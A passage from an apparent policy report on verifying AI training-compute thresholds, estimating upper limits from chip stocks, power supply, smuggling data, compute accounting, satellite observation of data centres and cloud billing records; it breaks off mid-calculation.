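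A regulator that wants to miss few runs can set a warning level below the legal threshold and investigate every estimate above it. To catch 95% of runs that are truly at 10^26, the warning level has to be about 6.5 × 10^25 if the error factor is 1.3, and 3.2 × 10^25 if it is 2. Interpolating between the two forecasts suggests that the first level would add about 12 models to the 81, and the second about 34. The extra work seems manageable if an investigation means asking for logs, but less so if it means a full safety evaluation. The workload also depends on how fast the industry grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, but its slow and fast scenarios gave 10 and 80.

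The EU already has something like a lower threshold. The Commission treats 10^23 operations of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose if it generates language or turns text into images or video. Developers of general-purpose models must record their training compute and provide the record on request, though some open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt. A regulator could therefore ask many developers for a figure well before they approached 10^25 operations, but it would have to know which developers to ask.

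A developer may also plan a run of 0.95 × 10^26 to stay below the threshold. This is legal and sacrifices little performance, because performance improves smoothly with compute and the last 5% adds only slightly to it. With an error factor of 1.3, an outside estimate would wrongly place that run above the threshold about 42% of the time, and would wrongly place a run of 1.05 × 10^26 below it about as often. Only the developer's logs could settle such a case, and even those might not be enough if the dispute is over what to count.

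A mistake of this size matters little for safety, since the two models would have nearly the same abilities. Using 3 × 10^26 operations and declaring 0.9 × 10^26 is much more serious. An outside estimate with an error factor of 2 would come out as low as the declared figure only about 4% of the time. But that calculation assumes the observer knows that the run exists and which chips it used.

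## Upper limits calculated from chip stocks and power supply

Even a verifier that cannot see an actor's workloads, and does not know whether a run exists, can calculate the largest run the actor could have carried out. Computation requires chips and electricity to power them, so an actor's chip count and power supply both limit how much it can compute. The verifier can use these limits to show that an actor did not cross a threshold, but not that it did.

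### From chips and megawatts to operations

If the verifier knows how many chips an actor has, it can put that number into the usual hardware formula. If it knows only a site's power supply, it first divides that by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the servers, networking and cooling:

limit from power = (site power ÷ power per chip) × peak rate × utilisation × time

When the verifier knows both the chip stock and the power supply, the lower of the two limits applies, because training needs both. A company with 100,000 H100s in a 70 MW building can run only about 50,000 of them at full power. A company with 100 MW and 30,000 H100s is limited by its chips.

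The H100's peak rate at 16-bit precision is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs about 3.4 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run of 10^26 operations in that time needs about 29,000 chips. The H100's maximum rated draw is 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. At 1.4 kW per chip, the run needs about 41 MW.

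The same figures can be used in reverse to calculate an upper limit on computation from a site's power supply. A 100 MW site can power about 71,000 H100s, which could perform at most 5.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at their peak rate, or 2.2 × 10^26 at 40% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, a 1 GW site would pass 10^26 operations in about four days.

Only the figure at peak rate is a true upper limit, because a very good developer might exceed 40% utilisation. Baker and colleagues give a range for chip utilisation from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and how well engineers have tuned it.

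With no limit on the length of the run, 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 operations after eight years, but Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years.

Newer chips raise the limits. Google's TPUv7 AI chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. Using 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the limits again, and Epoch AI believes that major AI companies now widely use it in training. The table assumes 2 kW per TPUv7, including overhead, and 40% utilisation except where it gives the peak.

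| | H100, 16-bit | H100, 8-bit | TPUv7, 16-bit | TPUv7, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | 15,000 | 13,000 | 6,400 |
| Site power for that run | 41 MW | 20 MW | 25 MW | 13 MW |
| 100 MW site, 90 days | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7.1 × 10^26 |
| 100 MW site, 90 days, at peak | 5.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 8.8 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| Time for a 1 GW site to reach 10^26 | 4.1 days | 2.0 days | 2.5 days | 1.3 days |

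Developers may find it harder to reach 40% of the 8-bit peak, because memory and networks do not speed up along with the arithmetic. But a verifier that wants a safe upper limit has to use the 8-bit figures unless it can show that the actor did not train in 8-bit. The EU's rules count 8-bit operations in full, so the change of format alone can double the total that a building could reach under those rules.

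The limit from power is less reliable than the limit from a chip count. An analyst must first find out the site's power supply, and the power per chip is uncertain too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, gives about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, or 1.2 kW each, which would raise the limits for the H100 by 17%. Baker and colleagues also point out that a chip's power use rises faster than its speed, so an operator with spare chips could run them slowly and get more operations from the same supply. A strict limit must therefore be based on the chip's most efficient setting.

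A verifier that does not know the chip type has to assume the most efficient one the actor could own. If it knew only the 170 MW power figure for Huawei's Horinger site and assumed H100s, it would calculate an upper limit of more than 120,000 chips, compared with the estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents.

### Counting the chips

The world's total stock of AI chips is far too large to set a useful limit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. In April, Epoch AI corrected an error of about one million, which it described as around 5% of the total. This implies a stock of about 20 million at that time, enough to carry out about 680 runs of 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. The stock has grown a lot since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about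 2.5-fold a year, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped two million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

A useful limit therefore needs to be calculated for a particular actor. Overcounting that actor's chips makes the limit looser but still valid, while undercounting them can make an actor that broke the rule appear compliant.

Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI divides their revenue by estimated prices. For the H100 and the similar H200, it assumes an average price of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. Nvidia has disclosed that it shipped four million chips of the H100's generation and three million of the next, Blackwell, through October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, and the larger error, about 15%, is small for this purpose. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals span about a factor of two.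 It has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's chips, because few analysts cover them.

Sales data overcount the chips in operation. Epoch AI does not subtract failed or retired chips, but if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of it, so removing all of them would barely lower the limit. Sellers also record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not be running until weeks or months later. The data exclude unsold chips in a maker's warehouse, but these matter only if someone can take them without a recorded sale.

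Chip ownership is a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. An upper limit based on the chips OpenAI owns would therefore be far too low. National limits have the same problem, because Chinese companies can generally rent chips abroad legally.

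Customs records can, in principle, show where chips went. Epoch AI uses them, along with data on domestic production, to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But the categories in these records are broad. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that the Taiwanese export figures it used put cheap laptops under the same heading as Nvidia's most expensive servers.

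China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling. Complete H100 and Blackwell servers cost roughly $35,000 to $49,000 per chip, so that amount would buy 65,000 to 91,000 chips. Some of the gap may be innocent, because countries differ in how they record goods in transit.

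Domestic production in China does not pass through customs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of computing power, measured by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused. Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for Huawei's volumes, so a secret production line would probably not appear in its data. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's expected computing power for 2026, but a run of 10^26 operations doesn't need much computing power by comparison.

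Public data on Chinese computing clusters undercount capacity, so they cannot set an upper limit. A Federal Reserve (2026) note that uses Epoch AI's data warns that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds. Legal imports may also make older counts out of date. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that a January 2026 US rule could permit exports of up to one million H200-class chips.

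### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and chips smuggled in despite the controls are the largest known gap in the count. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) put the figure for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. CNAS extrapolated from press reports of individual deals, including one order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. It also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it calls those data patchy and probably unreliable.

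Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. This figure combines two estimates. One starts from alleged cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each handles.

The last column of the following table shows how many 100-day runs of 10^26 operations the chips could carry out at the same time, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's comparison converts the CNAS estimate into H100-equivalents. The ChinaTalk estimate is by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst there.

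| Estimate | H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Runs of 10^26 in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 only | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 3.5 (0.4–20) |
| ChinaTalk, through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 15 (7–44) |
| Epoch AI, through 2025 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) | 23 (10–55) |

The three estimates overlap, but they support each other less than independent estimates would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its count of sellers partly on CNAS's work. Epoch AI's list of alleged cases adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000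 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts had not ruled on most of the allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

The largest uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumes a detection rate between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This is little better than a guess, and Epoch AI says the evidence is inconclusive. The exact rate hardly matters for a threshold of 10^26, because even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is ten times what one run would need. An upper limit for China that left out smuggled chips would be unreliable, and Epoch AI's own ownership data left them out until April 30, 2026.

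### Chip registries

Shavit's proposal to track chip sales would deal with these gaps by following each chip from the factory. Scher and Thiergart argue that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for data centres. A government could hide a site with 5,000 H100s fairly easily, because it uses only about as much power as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW. But fewer than 20 factories make the chips. Even a site this small could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days at 40% utilisation, and 20 such sites working together would have 100,000 chips.

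CNAS proposes more modest steps within existing US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security could require notice whenever a restricted chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. Chip designers could also add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and the bureau could make regular proof a condition of the export licence. Scher and Thiergart describe a version that measures how long a chip takes to answer servers in known places. Its weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

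A registry that starts now would have to find the chips already in use or wait for them to wear out. With the stock growing 2.5-fold a year, these chips would be 40% of the total after one year and 6% after three, though there would still be many millions of them. Inspectors would also have to see failed chips destroyed or put in monitored storage, since an operator could otherwise report working chips as broken.

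A chip registry would have to be very accurate to detect a single run of 10^26 FLOP. Completing that run in 100 days would take 29,000 H100s, about 0.15% of a stock of 20 million, so a registry that lost track of one chip in 700 could miss all of them. The registry could still make a much larger secret project difficult, because a run of 10^28 FLOP in the same time would need 2.9 million H100s, about 15% of that stock.

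### Why the limit is usually far above the truth

Even a perfect chip count gives only an upper limit on how much training an actor could have done. Google's chips train its models, serve users, select advertisements and run work for cloud customers, and Epoch AI considers it quite unclear which uses take the most computing power at the largest companies. If a company uses 80% of its capacity to serve users, its calculated limit is five times the computing power it could have used for training. The formula also treats all of an actor's chips as available for one run, even if they are in different countries.

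This is a serious problem for the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in two and a half days. A limit based on its capacity therefore can't rule out a run that crosses the threshold, even if the site spends 99% of the year serving users.

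Limits calculated from chips and power are therefore useful mainly for ruling out small actors. A university with 500 H100s would need 16 years to reach 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, so a verifier can rule it out unless it is pooling its chips with others. For all other actors, the verifier needs evidence of what the chips were doing.

### Compute accounting

An operator can lower its own limit by showing that most of its chip-hours went to permitted work. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. The verifier measures the total time the chips were active, confirms the declared uses and subtracts the chip time those uses would have needed. If the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run, the verifier can clear the operator without looking for the run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that secure hardware next to the chips could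 produce receipts for each workload, so that an operator could account for its chip-hours without revealing its code or data.

Measuring chip-hours is relatively easy. Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the units that feed each server, with cameras and tamper-evident seals to protect them. To confirm the declared work, the verifier could repeat random samples of it on a computer that both parties trust and check that the results match. Converting the confirmed operations into chip-hours is harder because it requires an assumption about utilisation:

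chip-hours credited = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

The verifier has to assume high utilisation here. If the operator's engineers were more efficient than the verifier believed, the declared work took less time than it appeared to, and the hours saved could have gone to a secret run.

Suppose an operator has 50,000 H100s and the rule prohibits runs above 10^26 operations. The chips could run for a total of 108 million chip-hours over 90 days, and meters show that they were active for 96.3 million. The operator declares a permitted training run and work serving users. The training run achieved 35% utilisation and serving users achieved 10%, but the verifier does not know this. It assumes 50% for training, a level that Baker and colleagues say is already common, and 15% for serving users.

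| Declared work | Operations confirmed | Chip-hours actually used | Chip-hours credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5 × 10^25 | 40.1 million | 28.1 million |
| Serving users | 2 × 10^25 | 56.2 million | 37.4 million |
| Total | 7 × 10^25 | 96.3 million | 65.5 million |

The verifier cannot account for 30.8 million chip-hours, although the operator hid nothing. At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, a run using those hours could perform at most 5.5 × 10^25 operations, so the operator passes the test. Without the accounting, the limit would have been calculated from all the active hours, giving 1.7 × 10^26 operations. But if a hidden run could have used 8-bit arithmetic, the limit for the remaining hours rises to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and the honest operator fails the test.

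Baker and colleagues recognise this risk of false alarms and propose that the verifier either work out the best utilisation achievable in practice or help the operator reach the level the verifier assumes. In the example, evidence that the declared training could not have exceeded 40% utilisation would raise its credit to 35.1 million chip-hours. The 8-bit limit would then fall to 8.5 × 10^25.

Repeated calculations cause another problem. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. If they repeat the whole forward pass, training takes 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6. An operator that claimed to do this but stored the results could use a quarter of the claimed operations for other work. The formula above prevents this by crediting only the operations the model needs, but it also lowers the credit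 for an honest operator that does repeat calculations. Baker and colleagues also consider estimating total operations from metered energy, or crediting hours in which a chip's power draw matches the pattern expected from the declared work, but they regard both methods as open research problems.

For some chips, the verifier can avoid estimating efficiency. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and only a slow link to the outside. The link would carry users' questions and the model's text answers, but not the much larger data exchanges of ordinary large-scale training. The verifier could then subtract every hour those chips were active from the chip-hours available for training, however inefficiently the chips worked. If the operator in the example had served its users this way, only 12 million chip-hours would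 be left, enough for 2.1 × 10^25 operations at 16-bit precision or 4.3 × 10^25 at 8-bit. The limits on communication might block permitted uses such as generating video, and training methods that need little communication could make them less effective.

Compute accounting works only for chips that the verifier knows about, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden clusters as a separate task. Accounting also gets harder as sites grow. A 1 GW site with 714,000 H100s has about 1.5 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and at 50% utilisation a run of 10^26 operations would use only 3.6% of them, or 1.8% with 8-bit arithmetic. Ruling out such a run would require the operator to account for more than 96% of the site's capacity, but the verifier's assumptions about utilisation could easily be wrong by a quarter. At that scale, accounting from declared operations can rule out a run of several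 times 10^27, but not one of 10^26.

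## Observation of data centres from satellites, permits and the grid

A verifier looking for undeclared chips must find undeclared sites and measure sites whose owners disclose little. Outsiders have become fairly good at measuring large data centres from satellite images and public records, but they usually start from a site already announced or reported. There is much less evidence that they could find a site its owner was hiding.

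The main public record is the dataset of AI data centres that Epoch AI launched in November 2025. A year later it covered 99 sites, which Epoch AI estimates can supply 15.7 gigawatts (GW) to their computing equipment and draw 20.4 GW in all. The largest, Colossus 2, has 1.25 GW for computing equipment and nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the dataset covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In September it covered 44%, from 86 sites, according to *AI data centers*. Capacity outside the dataset is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent sites and has studied the United States most closely.

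### From satellite images to chip numbers

The search for a data centre usually begins with a tip. The *New York Times*, for example, alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers looked through satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found buildings there, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes such images as poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch.

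An AI data centre differs from a warehouse or factory in having a combination of large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are also the main evidence of its size. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the amount of heat a site can remove is a good guide to the electricity its chips can use. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. Epoch AI converts these features into a cooling capacity with a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates

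IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total site power = IT power × peak overhead

IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than this equipment, such as lighting. The peak overhead is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak overhead of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

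Images of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), and the water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same figure.

Permits also help where images are ambiguous. US data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number and capacity of the generators. Their total capacity is often close to the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly likely to be much lower.

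If a company has not disclosed which chips are in a building, Epoch AI assumes they are the types the company was buying about three months before the building opened. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing the building's IT power by the power each chip needs.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its cooling model's results fell between 77% and 118% of the available reference values, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same values, so it may do worse at new sites. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. When analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard design, which has no obvious fans outside, although one such building can hold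 tens of thousands of chips.

Chip numbers are less certain than power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from the cooling equipment that four buildings at the site could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's directory gives a lower figure of 170 MW because one building had not opened and equipment reportedly fills only about 76% of the racks in the district. The resulting estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. A wrong guess about the chips matters even more with Nvidia's newer models than with H100s, because Horinger has only about 40% as much computing power per megawatt as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which uses the newer models.

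### OpenAI's site in Abilene

Crusoe built the eight buildings at the Abilene site, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to May 31, 2024. By June 2025, images showed cooling units in place at Building 1. An image from September 26 showed a finished building with many cars neatly parked outside, while trucks and construction equipment were still around Building 2. Crusoe announced four days later that the first phase was live.

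Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from company reports and others from its cooling and chip models. It settled on 147 MW, of which 103 MW is IT power. Each building has about 50,000 Nvidia chips, so the IT power is about 2.1 kW per chip. Each chip performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a building has the equivalent of about 127,000 H100s and the whole site slightly more than a million.

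The owners' figures are very close to these estimates. Eight buildings at 147 MW come to 1.18 GW, and the partners expected 1.2 GW, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. In September 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. But this agreement is weak evidence for the satellite method, because Crusoe had already reported 103 MW per building. The six estimates imply totals for the full site ranging from 1.1 to 1.5 GW, and this spread is a better guide to the method's accuracy.

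Company statements can also mislead about the number of chips. The heise online article gives the planned total as 400,000 "GB200" boards, or 800,000 chips. Epoch AI notes that companies quoting GB200 numbers usually mean single chips rather than two-chip boards. The power supply supports that reading, since 800,000 chips at 2.1 kW each would need more than 1.6 GW for the computing equipment alone.

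Opening dates were harder to estimate. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that they were operating by May 23. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports, citing Crusoe, that they were still offline in June. For the next two buildings, Epoch AI relied on Oracle's statement, and for the last two it extrapolated from the pace of earlier construction. Oracle has confirmed 618 MW of Epoch AI's current figure of 824 MW, leaving 206 MW unconfirmed.

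Images sometimes show that a site does not match its owner's announcements or permits. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from earlier that month, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company had been offered permits for 15. Local residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines.

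### Heat, electricity, water and purchases

Computers that run day and night keep a building within a narrow temperature range, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for this pattern with infrared satellites. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared especially promising for concealed sites. Neither proposal gives a minimum detectable size.

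Low resolution is one obstacle to finding data centres by their heat. Thermal images from the Landsat-8 satellite have a resolution of 100 metres, and clouds often block the view, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). A 10 MW data centre with a floor area of 2,000 square metres would fill a fifth of one pixel. The newer HotSat-2 resolves 3.5 metres, which should be enough to pick out a warm cooling plant, but smelters, paper mills and power stations also give off heat around the clock. Infrared is probably more useful for checking whether a known site is running, and Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this. Ordinary satellite images can also show whether a site is running. At Horinger, they showed water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured smears where fan blades were moving.

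Electricity records are available only with the utility's cooperation or through a spy inside it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that data centres have a high load that varies little between day and night. At 10 MW, such a load is visible to a utility but not unique. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Chemical plants, smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines can have similar loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW. A 0.1 MW site would be lost among millions of ordinary commercial customers.

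Connection records can reveal a site's planned size before it opens. The Memphis utility published a map showing a planned 150 MW substation for Colossus. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a third substation of similar size would also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's later announcement agreed with this estimate.

Water records appear to be the least studied of these sources. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 megajoules of heat, so a 100 MW site cooled entirely by evaporation would use roughly 3,600 cubic metres a day, and a 10 MW site would use 360. A water company might notice either amount, but many factories and power stations also use evaporative cooling. Air-cooled sites such as Abilene need far less water, so low water use would not rule out a data centre of any size.

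*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes monitoring purchases of data centre equipment, and Baker and colleagues add that suppliers' private documents could reveal hidden sites. Large cooling towers are probably the most useful purchases to track, since Koopmanschap and Barten report that they are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. Smaller sites can use the same chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. Even an order for large towers would only identify a candidate site, because ordinary data centres and other large buildings use them too.

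### The chance of finding a hidden site

The most specific published result comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer released in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. They explain this by the cooling equipment visible at each scale, assuming about 1 kW per H100-equivalent:

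| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical outdoor cooling | Where similar equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small condensers beside a container | 43% of US commercial buildings |

The classifier's perfect score above 10 MW does not show how likely it is to find a secret site of that size, because the test did not involve deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that their 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis. If a classifier searched a million industrial buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 false leads, about as many as there are data centres above 10 MW. Investigators would need other evidence to decide which sites to visit.

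Published assessments of deliberately hidden sites are mostly qualitative. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could confidently rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. They expect that further research could account for most of the rest, leaving around a million, which they suggest as a rough ceiling for the largest hidden site.

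*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. It counts more than 1,000 facilities with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, and presumably nobody was trying to hide most of them. This disagreement is a reason for caution about more optimistic claims for outside observation, although intelligence agencies may know much more than the public.

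None of these assessments estimates how long detection would take, but construction times give some idea. Building 1 at Abilene opened 16 months after land clearing began, and the first building at Horinger opened after 20 months. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show the clearing, but at that stage the site could become almost anything. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the Ajman project, images showed only two fenced yards and some storage units. Cooling equipment is much more distinctive, but it arrives late, and at Abilene's Building 1 it was in place only about three months before opening.

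At 40% utilisation, one Abilene building could perform 10^26 operations in 23 days. An observer who recognised such a site when the cooling units arrived would have only about four months to act before the site could finish a training run of that size.

### Concealed, self-powered and small sites

Satellites provide weaker evidence about data centres that are underground or in converted industrial buildings. Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary industrial building the easiest place to hide one, since deliveries and staff would attract little attention and less construction would be visible. They think both kinds of site are more practical than an underwater data centre, which they studied in detail.

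An underwater data centre would be hard to detect by its heat. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 150 to 200 MW, but Teague and colleagues calculate that in most coastal waters its heat would warm the surface by less than the natural variation. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km of the site, often inside the territorial waters of the country being monitored. Construction would be easier to spot, because only about 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. The operator would also find maintenance difficult, because engineers cannot easily replace a faulty connection on the seabed. Meta's cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B.

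An underground site avoids many of these difficulties but requires excavation and heat removal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that governments already use several methods to detect underground construction. It is unclear how well these methods would detect an underground data centre.

A data centre that generates its own power on site would not appear in the utility's consumption records, but its generators may be easy to see, as the turbines at Colossus were. Wasil and colleagues consider a data centre inside a power plant, which would be harder to detect because generators and waste heat are normal there.

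A more basic problem is that satellite searches may find the largest projects but miss runs at small sites that exceed legal compute thresholds. The 41 MW of H100s needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days could be split among five sites of less than 10 MW each, provided they could train one model together. With TPUv7 chips and 8-bit arithmetic, two such sites would be enough. A single site small enough for Clymer's classifier to miss could host a run that exceeds the EU's threshold.

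### What a known site may be doing

Satellites can sometimes distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, although *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt about this. The northern zone of the Horinger campus contains almost the same three-storey buildings as the other zones but far fewer cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that it was unlikely to house powerful AI chips. Dense cooling elsewhere on the campus is evidence of hardware that uses a lot of power, but it does not show whether that hardware is training a model or running one for users.

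Average electricity use does not show which kind of work a site is doing either. Epoch AI states that data centres typically draw 60–80% of their capacity, because some equipment is idle or under maintenance, and a site might draw that much for either kind of work. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that climate simulations and financial modelling can also use large amounts of power for long periods. More frequent measurements might reveal the rhythm of training, but they require a meter close to the site's power supply.

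Identifying the developer can be just as hard, because AI companies often do not disclose which sites they rent or how much of each they use. Epoch AI may therefore know a building's owner, cooling equipment and probable chips without knowing whose models run there.

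## What cloud providers' billing and usage records show

To bill its customers, a cloud provider has to know who is using its chips, which a satellite image does not show. Ansari ranks providers' commercial records as the most immediately available way to monitor large-scale computing. From these records, a provider can calculate the maximum amount of computing each customer could have done, and it can often make a good guess at whether the customer was training a model. But about half of frontier computing runs on chips owned by the developer's own parent company, so no outside provider has a record of it.

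### What a provider knows about its customers

*Governing Through the Cloud* draws on the privacy policies of six providers, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and CoreWeave, and on interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. It sorts their records into five groups:

| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
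| Identity and payment | Names, addresses, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing the work itself, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Same as for cluster records |
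| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Providers also meter the data that enters or leaves a cluster, and sometimes charge for it. They know which servers share a network and so could be working on the same job.

Only the workload group requires access to a customer's code or data, though some readings in the server group could expose details of that data. Not every provider has the server readings. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, rated 37 companies that rent out AI chips and found that services using AMD chips often lacked the detailed monitoring that the same companies offered with Nvidia chips.

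The billing records are the most dependable. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the US Commerce Department, points out that customers do not usually share an AI chip. Each chip-hour therefore usually belongs to a single account.

### From a bill to a number of operations

Suppose a customer rents 16,000 H100s for 60 days. The bill covers about 23 million chip-hours. At their peak 16-bit rate, the chips could perform

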